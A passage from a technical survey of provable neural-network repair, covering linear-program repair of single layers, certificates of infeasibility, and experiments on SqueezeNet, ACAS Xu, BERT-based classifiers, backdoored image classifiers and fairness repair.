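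The output is linear in the value weights of any single layer, for three reasons:

1. The activation channel doesn't change, so for a given input every neuron stays active or stays inactive.
2. The value channel's earlier layers don't change either, so the repaired layer receives the same numbers as before, and its weighted sums are linear in its weights.
3. Each later layer multiplies what it receives by fixed weights and zeroes a fixed set of neurons. Both steps are linear.

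If the weights of two value layers could change at once, the problem would again contain products of unknowns. The construction also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, where a value neuron uses the tangent line to the function at the input to its partner in the activation channel.

For an input x, changing the layer's weights by Δ therefore gives exactly the output N(x) + JΔ, where N(x) is the old output and J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's weights. For an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation. If linear inequalities describe the allowed outputs at each point, the repair is a linear program in Δ, and the solver can also minimise the size of Δ.

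The example that Sotoudeh and Thakur work through has a network that computes −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) for x ≥ 0. It outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5, and the specification requires outputs in [−1, −0.8] and [−0.2, 0]. Let p be the change in the first neuron's weight, and q and r the changes in the second neuron's weight and bias. Then

f(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5p and f(1.5) = −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r.

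The smallest total change that meets both requirements is p = 0.6, q ≈ 1.13 and r = 0.

Theorem 5.4 of the paper gives the algorithm's guarantee for finitely many points. If the algorithm returns a network, that network satisfies the specification with the smallest possible change to the chosen layer. If it returns nothing, no change to that layer alone can make the decoupled network satisfy the specification. The proof is short because the linear program's constraints exactly encode the specification.

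### From regions to key points

The repair leaves the activation channel unchanged, so it also preserves the linear regions, the pieces of input space on which every neuron keeps its state. The decoupled network is linear in the input on each piece, both before and after the repair. A linear function maps a flat-sided piece into a convex set exactly when it maps all the corners into that set. The infinitely many constraints therefore reduce to constraints at the corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points.

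Suppose their example network must instead give outputs in [−0.8, −0.4] for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. The second neuron becomes active at x = 1, so the pieces are [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5]. The four key points are the endpoints of these pieces, with x = 1 counted once for each piece.

The input 1 has to appear twice because the output of a repaired decoupled network can jump there. In an ordinary network, a ReLU neuron outputs zero at the point where it becomes active. In the decoupled one, the second value neuron becomes active at x = 1 with the value q + r, which need not be zero. The output at 1 is therefore −1 − p when approached from the left and −1 − p + q + r when approached from the right. Sotoudeh and Thakur print the first expression for both, presumably by mistake, but their solution, p = −0.2 with everything else unchanged, also satisfies the correct constraints.

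Theorem 6.4 extends the guarantee to regions, provided the activation functions are piecewise linear. If the linear program over the key points has no solution, no change to that layer's value weights satisfies the specification on the whole region. Any solution to the program satisfies the specification at every point in the region, which sampling could not guarantee.

Finding the pieces takes the most computation. Their number can grow exponentially, and Sotoudeh and Thakur say that existing methods handle only two-dimensional regions for networks the size of ACAS Xu. They therefore repaired φ8, whose region has five dimensions, on ten random two-dimensional slices, and even these produced more than 150,000 key points. A repair that succeeds on the slices may still fail elsewhere in the region, but if repair is infeasible on any slice, it is infeasible on the whole region.

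### How far the proof reaches

A certificate from the decoupled network applies only to networks with the same linear regions as the original. Changing the last layer's weights keeps those regions the same if the layer has no activation function of its own, because no neuron's state depends on those weights. The decoupled and ordinary networks therefore still compute the same function, so if the linear program for the last layer has no solution, the ordinary network's last layer can't be repaired either.

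For inner layers the conclusion doesn't carry over. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.95),

which equals 0.05 everywhere on [0, 1]. It meets the accuracy constraints of the running example and breaks the safety property. Both neurons are active throughout [0, 1]. A change to the value weights of the first layer, or of the last, therefore leaves a straight line on that interval, and the multipliers 1/2, 1/2 and 1 prove both linear programs infeasible. Freeing all the value weights together would not help, because the output would still be a straight line.

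The ordinary network has a repair that changes the first layer alone:

f(x) = ReLU(20/9 · x) − ReLU(40/9 · x − 20/9).

This is the tent function. The output weights are still 1 and −1, but the bends have moved to 0 and 0.5, inside [0, 1]. The activation channel rules out moving the bends. Sotoudeh and Thakur list repairing the activation weights as future work.

A decoupled repair may also exist where the ordinary network has none, because decoupling changes the architecture. So neither a feasible nor an infeasible result for an inner layer of the decoupled network shows whether the ordinary network can be repaired.

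### Infeasibility that comes from the encoding

φ8 allows either of two advisories, but a linear program can't encode that choice because all its constraints must hold at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced φ8 with a stricter property that requires, at each key point, whichever of the two advisories the original network favoured.

This choice can make a solvable problem infeasible. Suppose a frozen network is a straight line on [0, 1], f(0) must lie in [−0.1, 0.1], f(1) in [0.9, 1.1], and f(0.5) must be either at most 0.2 or at least 0.5. The line f(x) = x meets all these requirements. If the original network outputs 0 everywhere, choosing between the two options for f(0.5) based on that output means requiring f(0.5) ≤ 0.2. But f(0.5) is the average of f(0) and f(1), so it is at least 0.4, and the program has no solution.

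The per-point choice also allows two corners of the same linear piece to receive different advisories, and the property can then fail between them. If weak left, clear of conflict and strong left score (0, 5, 1) at one corner and (5, 0, 1) at another, the property holds at both corners, but halfway between them the scores are (2.5, 2.5, 1) and strong left wins with the lowest score. Sotoudeh and Thakur write that any network satisfying the stricter property also satisfies φ8, but this is guaranteed only if all corners of a piece get the same advisory.

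In this experiment the solver found a repair in the last layer and reported every other layer infeasible. Those reports are proofs only about the value channel and the stricter property, so repairing one of those layers in the ordinary network might still satisfy φ8 as Katz and colleagues wrote it. Proving that no repair of a layer can satisfy φ8 would require certificates that together rule out every way of assigning one of the two advisories to each piece. A single certificate that uses only a few pieces rules out many assignments at once.

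### What other methods prove when they fail

What a failure means depends on which solutions the method was able to consider.

| Method | Weights it may change | What a proved failure rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear program for the last layer | the last layer | every choice of last-layer weights |
| Linear program for a decoupled inner layer | one layer of the value channel | repairs that keep the linear regions |
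| Architecture-preserving linear program | one layer's weights and all biases from that layer on | repairs that keep the neuron states the program prescribes |
| Solver for logical formulas | a chosen few weights | every value of those weights, with all others frozen |
| Mixed-integer program | one layer, within bounds | every choice within the bounds |
| Any method that runs out of time | | nothing |

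Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the second copy of the weights. They change the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones, so no unknowns are multiplied together. For each input, they add inequalities that keep every neuron in the state it had in the original network or at an earlier step of the repair. The resulting linear formula implies the specification, so every solution is a correct repair. A correct repair can still violate the formula, because it may switch a neuron on or off.

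Repairing a network over a whole region requires one more restriction, because its output can meet a limit at the corners and exceed it in between. Tao and colleagues show a repaired network that meets an upper limit of 0.4 at both ends of [1.5, 3], with outputs of 0.35 and 0.4, but reaches 0.532 at x = 2, where a neuron's output bends. Their method therefore first moves such bends out of the region, so that the network is linear across it, and then repairs the corners.

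This method also fails on the network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.95). Both neurons are active at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the formula keeps them active there, so the three outputs again lie on a line. The Farkas certificate is the same, and the tent function again shows that the certificate doesn't apply to the architecture as a whole. Tao and colleagues describe an empty result only as inability to repair the network with the given arguments, which include the layer to change and the order in which to move bends.

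Exact methods for ordinary networks must treat the neuron states as unknowns, along with the weights. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Strichman, 2022) frees one or two weights, freezes the rest, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any values of the free weights satisfy the property for all inputs in the region. An SMT solver decides whether logical formulas over numbers can be true. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no values of those weights work, and the paper suggests freeing more weights or different ones.

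An infeasibility proof applies only to the set of weights left free and to its subsets, so a proof for a whole layer covers every smaller choice of weights within it. To save time, Cohen and Stricman propose dropping a weight from all further combinations once it has failed on its own, though they acknowledge that this can miss valid repairs. In one of their tests, a small network also had to keep at least 1,500 of 1,562 sample points correct, and Z3 proved that none of its 22 weights could give a repair alone. The rule would have left no pairs to try, yet 18 pairs gave a repair.

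A mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can encode the neuron states when one layer's weights are free and the list of inputs is finite. For a neuron with weighted sum s between l < 0 and u > 0, output z and a variable d that is 0 or 1, the constraints are

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·d, z ≤ s − l·(1 − d).

With d = 1 the constraints force z = s, and with d = 0 they force z = 0. The bounds l and u must hold for all the weights under consideration, or the solver may report infeasibility when a repair exists. For example, setting u to 0.8 for the network f(x) = ReLU(wx + b) makes the requirement f(0.5) ≥ 1 infeasible, although w = 2 and b = 0 meet it.

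### Certificates for problems with cases

When a solver branches over neuron states, its proof of infeasibility is a tree with a certificate at the end of each branch. Gokavarapu describes how a verification solver records the neuron states each certificate depends on and concludes that at least one of them must be false in any solution. The solver can reuse that conclusion in other branches.

The same scheme works for repair. Let f(x) = ReLU(wx + b), with w and b free, and keep the requirements of the running example. At the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 the neuron can be active or inactive, which makes eight combinations. Two arguments cover them all:

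- If the neuron is inactive at 0.5, then f(0.5) = 0, which is less than 1.
- If it is active at 0.5, then w/2 + b ≥ 1. At the other two inputs, ReLU(s) is at least s whatever the neuron's state, so b ≤ 0.1 and w + b ≤ 0.1. Half of each of these plus the whole of −w/2 − b ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −0.9.

The second certificate relied on a single neuron state, so it rules out four of the eight combinations. Unless certificates cover several combinations at once, the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and inputs.

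A timeout leaves some branches open. Cohen and Stricman stop each attempt after ten minutes and count timeouts separately from proved failures. Sotoudeh and Thakur make the same distinction in one experiment, where their solver proves two layers infeasible and runs out of time on a third. When a repair tool reports both outcomes as "failed", users can't tell whether it proved infeasibility or ran out of time. The closed branches of an unfinished tree are still valid. If every branch where a certain neuron is inactive at a certain input is closed, any repair must make that neuron active at that input.

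### Which requirements are in conflict

The constraints with nonzero multipliers in a Farkas certificate have no common solution by themselves, so they show where the conflict is. They form an infeasible core if the rest become solvable no matter which one is removed. A standard way to find a core is to remove the constraints one at a time, putting each back only if the remaining system has a solution. This takes one solve per constraint.

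In the running example, f(0) ≤ 0.1, f(1) ≤ 0.1 and f(0.5) ≥ 1 form a core, which does not include the lower limits f(0) ≥ −0.1 and f(1) ≥ −0.1. A system can have several cores, and it has no solution until at least one constraint is removed from each. If the program contains the key points 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.5, the constraint at each key point forms a core with f(0) ≤ 0.1 and f(1) ≤ 0.1. Dropping f(0) ≤ 0.1 breaks both cores, while dropping one of the key points breaks only one.

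A core also helps distinguish a contradictory specification from one that is infeasible because of frozen layers. Suppose every constraint in the core applies to a particular input. If no output satisfies all the constraints at one of these inputs, no function can meet them, and the specification has to change. If every input has an allowed output, some ReLU network meets the whole core, because a large enough network can take any chosen values at finitely many inputs. The conflict then comes from the frozen layers or the size of the network. The running example's core involves three different inputs, each with an allowed output, so the frozen layer is the place to look.

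### The smallest relaxation

To measure how far apart the requirements are, one gives each of them a slack variable, an amount by which the network may miss it, and minimises the slack. Let s₀ and s₁ be the slack for the accuracy limits at 0 and 1, and s the slack for safety:

f(0) ≤ 0.1 + s₀, f(1) ≤ 0.1 + s₁, f(x) ≥ 1 − s on [0.45, 0.55].

Adding the inequalities with the multipliers of the certificate gives the price of a solution:

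s₀/2 + s₁/2 + s ≥ 0.9.

A unit of slack on safety is worth as much as two units on one accuracy limit. How large the relaxation has to be depends on which requirements may move:

| Requirements that may move | Smallest relaxation | Resulting output on [0, 1] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety only | 0.9 | constant 0.1 |
| Both accuracy limits, by equal amounts | 0.9 each | constant 1 |
| Only the limit on f(1) | 2 | 0.1 + 2x |
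| All three, by equal amounts | 0.45 each | constant 0.55 |

The slope in the third row must be larger than the inequality above suggests. A slope of 1.8 would be enough if the safety condition applied only at x = 0.5, but with f(0) held at 0.1, the line must reach 1 by x = 0.45.

If the solver minimises s₀ + s₁ + s, it violates the safety property, because doing so takes a total slack of 0.9, while satisfying it takes 1.8. Multiplying s by a factor above 2 reverses the choice, and the network then meets the safety property exactly. Linear slack thus avoids a defect of the squared penalty applied earlier to the same frozen network, which never reached the safe output for any finite weight L.

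Cohen and Stricman relax the accuracy requirement by turning each sample point into a constraint that the solver may drop, as long as it keeps at least a given number. A threshold such as "at least 1,500 of 1,562" is easier to interpret than a total amount of slack, but the solver must also search over which points to drop, which adds cases to a problem that already has many. An "unsatisfiable" result at a threshold of 1,500 also doesn't rule out a repair that keeps 1,499.

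One remedy is to relax the specification, and the table shows how much relaxation is needed when the first layer is frozen. If the first layer can change, the tent function satisfies the specification without any relaxation.

### Unrealizable specifications in synthesis

Other fields that build systems from specifications call this problem unrealizability. In reactive synthesis, a controller must respond to each input before receiving the next one. A specification can be unrealizable even though every sequence of inputs has a correct sequence of outputs. For example, no controller can turn a light on exactly when someone will press a button one step later. The proof is a strategy for the environment, which is to press the button at the next step if and only if the light is off. In repair, the verifier corresponds to the environment because it chooses the counterexample after the weights are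 fixed.

Unrealizable cores are the counterpart of infeasible cores. Suppose a controller shares one resource between two clients and must serve client A whenever A requests it, serve client B whenever B requests it, never serve both at once, and never serve a client that hasn't requested it. The first three requirements conflict when both clients request the resource at once, so they form a core that excludes the fourth. An engineer can drop one of the three or add the assumption that the clients never make simultaneous requests. Adding the assumption corresponds to shrinking the input region of a property.

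Program synthesis searches for a program that meets a specification and uses only the expressions a grammar allows. If the grammar allows only x, the constants 0 and 1, addition and subtraction, every expression equals ax + b for some integers a and b. To compute |x|, such an expression would have to output 1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1. But its value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1, so it would output 1 there instead of 0. The same argument ruled out the frozen network, and here too a finite list of examples proves that no program in an infinite set works.

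*Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) automates proofs that no program in a given grammar meets a specification. It translates the grammar into a program that makes arbitrary choices, then uses a standard analysis tool to prove that no run of that program produces the required outputs on all the examples. A follow-up, *Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu and colleagues, 2020), computes a set that contains every list of outputs the grammar can produce on the examples. If the required list lies outside the set, no program in the grammar meets the specification. Because the set may be too large, the method can miss an unrealizable problem, but it never rules out a realizable one.

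The linear program of Tao and colleagues errs in the opposite direction. It leaves out some networks that the architecture can represent, so any solution it finds is valid, but its infeasibility doesn't prove that no solution exists. Such a proof needs a set that includes every network the architecture can represent. The eight-case argument above used such a set. At two of the inputs, it replaced ReLU(s) with "anything that is at least s", which allowed more behaviour than any real neuron has, and still no solution existed.

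## Experiments that repair one layer and freeze the rest

Repairing a single layer makes the search much easier, but with the other layers frozen, there may be no weights for that layer that satisfy the specification. A few published experiments give enough detail to show whether a failure came from the frozen layers, the architecture or the method.

### Repairing SqueezeNet one layer at a time

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied their decoupled-network method to SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, after cutting it down to nine classes. The network correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary test images from those classes and 18.6% of 752 natural adversarial examples, which are photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong.

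The repaired network had to classify all of these images correctly. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran the linear program separately on each of ten layers, for sets of 100, 200, 400 and all 752 images. They compared it with fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights by gradient descent until the network classifies every image in the set correctly. They measured the accuracy lost on about 500 ordinary images, so one percentage point is about five images.

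| Images to fix | Layers with a repair | Points lost, best single layer | Points lost, fine-tuning all weights (two settings) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

With all 752 images, the solver ran out of time on one layer and proved that two others have no repair. Both of those layers could be repaired for 400 of the images, so each conflict involves at least one of the remaining 352.

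Fine-tuning fitted all 752 images, so SqueezeNet's architecture has suitable weights. The two failures therefore came from what the method kept fixed, which included the neuron states. Changing one of these two layers in the ordinary network, where those states can change, might still work.

Neither method had a hard accuracy constraint, and the conclusion would be weaker with one. If the repaired network could lose at most six points of accuracy, fine-tuning would not show that the architecture has a solution, because it lost at least 13.4. The best single-layer repair lost only 5.3, but it is a decoupled network, which the original architecture may not be able to represent.

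Sotoudeh and Thakur also trained single layers by gradient descent, and those networks never got more than 28% of the images right. This is poor evidence that no repair exists, because training stopped as soon as accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the images, and Sotoudeh and Thakur say the images share no feature from which the network could generalise.

### What later layers cannot undo

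An input's features are the numbers that the frozen early layers output for it. If two inputs have the same features, the network gives them the same output, whatever the later layers are. For example, a frozen first layer with the single neuron ReLU(x − 0.5) turns both 0 and 0.45 into 0. The running example requires f(0) ≤ 0.1 and f(0.45) ≥ 1, so no later layers can satisfy it, however many or large they are.

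If repair can change only the last layer, the requirements on different inputs can conflict even when the inputs' features differ. Suppose four inputs have the features (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the score must be at least 1 for the first two and at most 0 for the other two. The first two feature vectors add up to (1, 1), and so do the other two. Because the last layer computes a weighted sum plus a bias, the two pairs of scores must have the same total. But the requirements imply a total of at least 2 for the first pair and at most 0 for the second. The frozen two-neuron network had the same kind of conflict, where one feature vector was the average of two others.

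Freeing one more hidden layer can remove this second kind of conflict. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(h₁ − h₂) − ReLU(h₂ − h₁) gives the four feature vectors the scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. Such a function could not help in the first example, where the features were identical.

Nearly identical features cause a milder problem. If the last layer's weight vector has length R, the scores of two inputs can differ by at most R times the distance between their features. If that distance is 0.01 and the scores must differ by 1, R must be at least 100. Weights that large exist, but they can change the scores of many other inputs, so the repair may satisfy the specification but badly damage the network's performance.

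### Counting free weights

With d features, a last layer can give any scores to d + 1 inputs if their features are affinely independent (for three inputs, this means that their features don't lie on one line). By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups that share a weighted average, and no last layer can separate those groups. The last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, so the last layer can give any scores to 51 inputs with affinely independent features, but the scores required for 52 inputs may conflict.

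Having more constraints than free weights does not prove that a repair is impossible, because many of the constraints may not limit the solution. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired φ8 on slices of the ACAS Xu network N₂,₉, the last layer's 255 weights and biases had to satisfy score comparisons at more than 150,000 key points. The linear program still had a solution, because nearly all the comparisons held already. In an equally large random sample of points, the original network violated the property at only three.

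### WARP and two-class output layers

The argument for repairing a layer other than the last is strongest when there are few classes, because the last layer then has few weights. *WARP* tests it on two language models, BERT and DistilBERT, using two tasks with two classes each. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence as positive or negative, and in RTE, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. WARP freezes the output layer, which has 2 × 768 weights, and changes the layer before it, which has 768 × 768.

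For each input, the method computes the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other one. It approximates the effect of a weight change on every margin by a linear function and solves a quadratic program with three parts:

- The inputs to be fixed should reach a margin of at least 1, but each may fall short at a price.
- The inputs to be preserved must keep a margin of at least 0.3.
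- The change to the weights should be small.

The method then updates the weights, recomputes the approximation and repeats until every input to be fixed has its margin. It needed four to six rounds at its default settings.

The table shows the results, along with those of same-layer training, which changes the same layer by gradient descent. The clean inputs are those the network classified correctly before the repair.

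| Task and model | Inputs fixed / preserved | Repaired by WARP | Repaired by same-layer training | Clean inputs still correct after WARP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 108 / 800 | 100% | 75.9% | 91.4% |
| SST-2, BERT | 105 / 800 | 100% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 47 / 200 | 100% | 62.7% | 83.8% |
| RTE, BERT | 50 / 200 | 100% | 45.5% | 86.2% |

Same-layer training fell short in all four settings although the layer had a repair each time.

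The paper reports no attempt to repair the output layer, so these experiments do not show that the layer was too small. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of inputs does not settle the question either. With two classes, only the difference between the output layer's two rows affects the decision, so the layer has 768 effective weights and one effective bias. On RTE there are at most 250 inputs to fix or preserve, well below 769, so an output-layer repair exists unless the features are affinely dependent. On SST-2 there are about 900 inputs. A 1965 theorem by Cover implies that, for points in general position in 768 dimensions, half of all two-class labellings are linearly separable at 1,538 points, and nearly all are at 900. Real features may be far from general position, so an output-layer repair could still have failed, and it would take a test to find out.

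The preceding layer also has fewer effective degrees of freedom than its 589,824 weights. If each of its neurons responded with a fixed slope to all inputs, any change to the weights would alter the score difference by a weighted sum of the layer's 768 inputs, so only 768 numbers would matter. Any freedom beyond that comes from neurons whose slopes differ between inputs. By default, WARP also restricts each update to rank 2, which leaves 2 × 768 = 1,536 unknowns per round, as many as the output layer has weights. The paper gives the number of unknowns as 3,072, which is the size of the adapter used in same-layer training.

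The preserved inputs determine how much of the network's correct behavior survives the repair. Without any, only about 1% of clean SST-2 inputs stayed correct. The repair came close to reversing every decision, which in a two-class task fixes every mistake and breaks every correct answer. With 2,400 preserved inputs, 95.8% of clean inputs stayed correct for DistilBERT and 95.5% for BERT.

### WARP's sensitivity score

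WARP also computes a score, κ, and a low κ is meant to indicate that the quadratic program will be hard to satisfy. For each direction in which WARP may change the layer, it calculates how strongly the change moves the margin, given the frozen output weights and the current slopes of the neurons. κ is the square root of the sum of the squares of these numbers. Before repair, κ was 5.43 and 4.79 for the two DistilBERT models but only 0.58 and 0.52 for the BERT models. WARP therefore first trains the repair layer and the output layer on eight extra examples for up to 30 steps and keeps the weights from the step with the highest κ. This raised the BERT scores to 1.31 and 1.60.

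The paper reports no repair attempt from the original weights with low κ, so it does not test whether a low score predicts failure. A low score may not predict it. For a single unknown weight change β, the constraint aβ ≥ 1 has a solution for every nonzero a, and a small a only makes β larger. The pair aβ ≥ 1 and −aβ ≥ 1 has no solution, however large a is. A sensitivity score measures the size of a, while infeasibility depends on how the constraints of different inputs combine.

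A low score can still make a run fail, because large changes make the linear approximation inaccurate and the objective may penalise a shortfall less than a large change. With WARP's settings, the one-weight problem is to minimise β² + 50ξ subject to aβ + ξ ≥ 1 and ξ ≥ 0, where ξ is the shortfall. The optimal solution has a shortfall whenever a is below 0.2, even though β = 1/a would satisfy the constraint with no shortfall.

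The only infeasible case in the paper is BERT on RTE with rank 1 updates. That program had 768 unknowns and 250 inputs, so a shortage of free weights does not explain the failure. Ranks 2, 8 and 32 all succeeded, so the layer had a solution. BERT on SST-2 had a lower κ than BERT on RTE at the default rank, 1.31 versus 1.60, and its rank 1 repair succeeded. One pair is weak evidence, but it does not support κ as a predictor.

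### Changing the early layers instead

The opposite choice is to freeze the last layers and change the ones before them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement*, present a tool called ProRepair that does this in two steps:

1. For each input to be fixed, it searches near the current features for a small box of feature vectors that the frozen last layers provably classify correctly.
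2. It trains the early layers by gradient descent until each input's features move close enough to the centre of its box.

Freezing the last layers, unlike freezing the first, lets the early layers move two inputs apart, but the network can only produce outputs that the frozen part gives for some feature vector. ProRepair reports a failure if it finds no box or uses up its training steps, but neither outcome proves that no repair exists.

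Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair on backdoored image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. The repaired network had to classify 50 triggered images correctly. They ran 24 combinations of network, data set and attack, and compared ProRepair with two linear-programming methods, one by Sotoudeh and Thakur and the other by Tao and colleagues. Both linear-programming methods keep neuron states fixed, and in these tests they changed late layers.

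ProRepair fixed all 50 images every time. The decoupled method ran out of memory in three settings, and the architecture-preserving method failed in two, which Ma and colleagues attribute to linear programs without a solution. In both of those, ProRepair found suitable weights for the same architecture:

| Setting | Original accuracy | ProRepair | Decoupled network | Architecture-preserving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
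| VGG11 on SVHN, TrojanNN attack | 95.2% | 94.5% | 48.0% | no repair |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10, BNA2O attack | 91.5% | 89.7% | 36.6% | no repair |
| VGG11 on GTSRB, Blend attack | 97.6% | 96.7% | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The first two rows repeat the SqueezeNet pattern, in which a restricted search had no solution even though the architecture had one. In the third row, every method fixed the 50 images, but the two linear programs destroyed the network's accuracy on traffic signs. Neither linear program's result would count as a repair under a hard limit on lost accuracy.

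Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the features. In one case they plotted, the architecture-preserving method left the features unchanged and altered the last layers so much that the regions for different classes merged. Accuracy fell by about 40 points, compared with 1.5 for ProRepair. They ran the other tools themselves, and different settings might have given better results. Still, their explanation fits the earlier point that nearby features need large weights to separate them.

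Repair by linear programming is harder when the property covers a region. On a handwritten-digit network, the architecture-preserving method had to repair boxes in which 16 pixels could vary. Such a box has 65,536 corners, and the method adds constraints for each corner. Of 20 attempts, one had an infeasible program and one ran out of memory. The successful repairs reduced accuracy by up to 20 points.

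### Single-layer failures on ACAS Xu

Goldberger and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest change to one layer that gives chosen inputs the right outputs. Repairing the last layer requires only a linear program, but for other layers they used the verification tool Marabou, and the running time can grow exponentially. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that this method repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network in a few days. Computing time was the limit, so the result doesn't show that further repairs were impossible.

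Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired N₂,₉ for φ8 by changing only its last layer. The repair broke none of 5,466 test points that the original network had handled correctly, and it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples not used in the repair. Fine-tuning all the weights for 1,000 passes over the data broke 650 of the correct points, and the network still failed on 181 points in the fine-tuning sample.

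Their solver reported every other layer infeasible, but the frozen weights were not the obstacle, because an ordinary ReLU network can satisfy φ8 by changing any one of its layers. One way is to choose an input x₀ at which the network already obeys the property, then set the chosen layer's weights to zero and its biases to the values its neurons have at x₀. The layer then outputs the same values for every input, so the network always outputs f(x₀), which is allowed.

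The same argument applies to φ2, which Ma and colleagues used to compare region repairs on 36 ACAS Xu networks. The architecture-preserving method repaired 8, even after they split the region by hand into more than 500 parts, while ProRepair repaired all 36. If one of these networks obeys φ2 at some input, a single-layer repair exists for it, so the 28 failures can't show that repairing one layer is not enough. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to the method's requirement that neurons keep the same state across each part.

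The 36 successes are also less informative than they look, because a constant network would have passed too. Ma and colleagues did not have the networks' training and test data, so they could not measure accuracy and instead report the number of parts into which ProRepair split the region. On ACAS Xu, a frozen layer becomes an obstacle only when the specification combines requirements that no single output meets, such as φ3 and φ6 together, or adds accuracy constraints.

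### Why fairness repair always finds a solution

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, ProF, repairs two-class networks that assess people, for example for credit, so that the decision doesn't change when only a protected attribute such as gender or age changes. It first trains every layer except the last to bring the features of people who differ only in that attribute closer together. It then freezes those layers and solves a mixed-integer program for the last one. For each person in the repair set, a zero-or-one variable sets the class for that person's whole group of similar people.

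ProF removed all proven unfairness on the 100 people in the repair set in each of 22 settings. This was guaranteed because the program always has a solution. A last layer with zero weights gives everyone the same class, which is fair by this definition. ProF accounts for accuracy only through the training loss in the first step and the preference for small changes in the second. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average across the nine settings with one protected attribute. The result therefore doesn't show how often freezing the features would make a fair network impossible if accuracy had to stay above a fixed limit.

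The first step uses the fact that inputs with equal features get equal decisions. This helps when the specification requires the same output for those inputs, but it prevents repair when the specification requires different outputs.

The paper's worked example also shows how a method can introduce a conflict that the actual features don't cause. The network's last layer computes 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ from the features h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), with x₁ in [0, 8] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Each feature can reach 14, but their sum never exceeds 16. A method that tracks only the range of each feature must also handle the pair (14, 14), which no input produces.

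Suppose we add a hard accuracy constraint, so that the whole region must score at least zero while the input (12, 0), which lies outside it, must score below zero. The last layer 1 − (h₁ + h₂)/20 meets both requirements, scoring at least 0.2 in the region and −0.2 at the extra input. But the extra input's features, (12, 12), lie inside the box of feature ranges, so a method that requires non-negative scores on the whole box would report that no last layer works. ProF uses tighter bounds that relate the features to the inputs. These bounds limit h₁ + h₂ to 19.6, so the same last layer passes.

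### Separating a feature limit from poor training

When a trained last layer fails, either the features rule out a solution or training didn't reach one. Solving for the last layer exactly, as a linear program over a finite list of inputs, distinguishes the two cases. If the program has a solution, the features were good enough for those inputs, and if it has none, the Farkas multipliers identify the inputs whose features conflict.

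Training can fail to find a last layer that separates the classes even when one exists. Suppose a single feature is 0.50 for an input of the first class and 0.51 for an input of the second. The score 200h − 101 separates them, giving −1 and +1, and a linear program finds such a layer immediately. Gradient descent on the usual logistic loss, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, needs more than a million steps to reach the same margins, because the gradients from the two inputs point in nearly opposite directions. After 10,000 steps, the network would appear unable to separate the inputs.

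If the program has no solution, its smallest relaxation shows how much of the remaining error comes from the features. For the frozen two-neuron network, the largest violation can be reduced to 0.45 but no further. A trained last layer whose largest violation is 0.45 is therefore as good as these features allow. If the largest violation is 0.8, the layer has also been trained badly, and more training could reduce the violation by up to 0.35.

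Comparing the conflicting inputs' features after each layer also shows which layers to unfreeze. If two inputs that need incompatible outputs have the same features after layer 3, changing only later layers can't help, so the repair has to include layer 3 or an earlier one. If the features stay distinct through the last hidden layer and only their weighted averages coincide, unfreezing that layer as well may be enough, as it was for the four inputs with features (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

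## Experiments in which every weight may change

If a repair loop is allowed to change every weight and still fails, frozen layers can't be the cause. Either no weights for that architecture satisfy the specification, or the search missed some that do. Distinguishing these cases requires a method that always finds a solution if one exists. Nobody has such a method for deep networks of practical size, but one exists for models that are straight lines.

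### Regression models, where the exact answer is known

In the database-index experiment from the first section, Boetius and colleagues repaired 100 straight-line models with two counterexample-guided loops, Ouroboros and SpecRepair, and with an exact solver.

Any model that a loop repaired has a suitable line, so the solver's successes should include all of the loops' successes, apart from the small safety margin in the experiment. Subtracting the solver's 28 failures at an allowed error of 100 positions, and its 3 at 150, splits each loop's failures into two kinds:

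| Allowed error | Loop | Repaired | Failed | No suitable line exists | Suitable line missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Ouroboros | 30 | 70 | 28 | 42 |
| 100 | SpecRepair | 58 | 42 | 28 | 14 |
| 150 | Ouroboros | 77 | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| 150 | SpecRepair | 94 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

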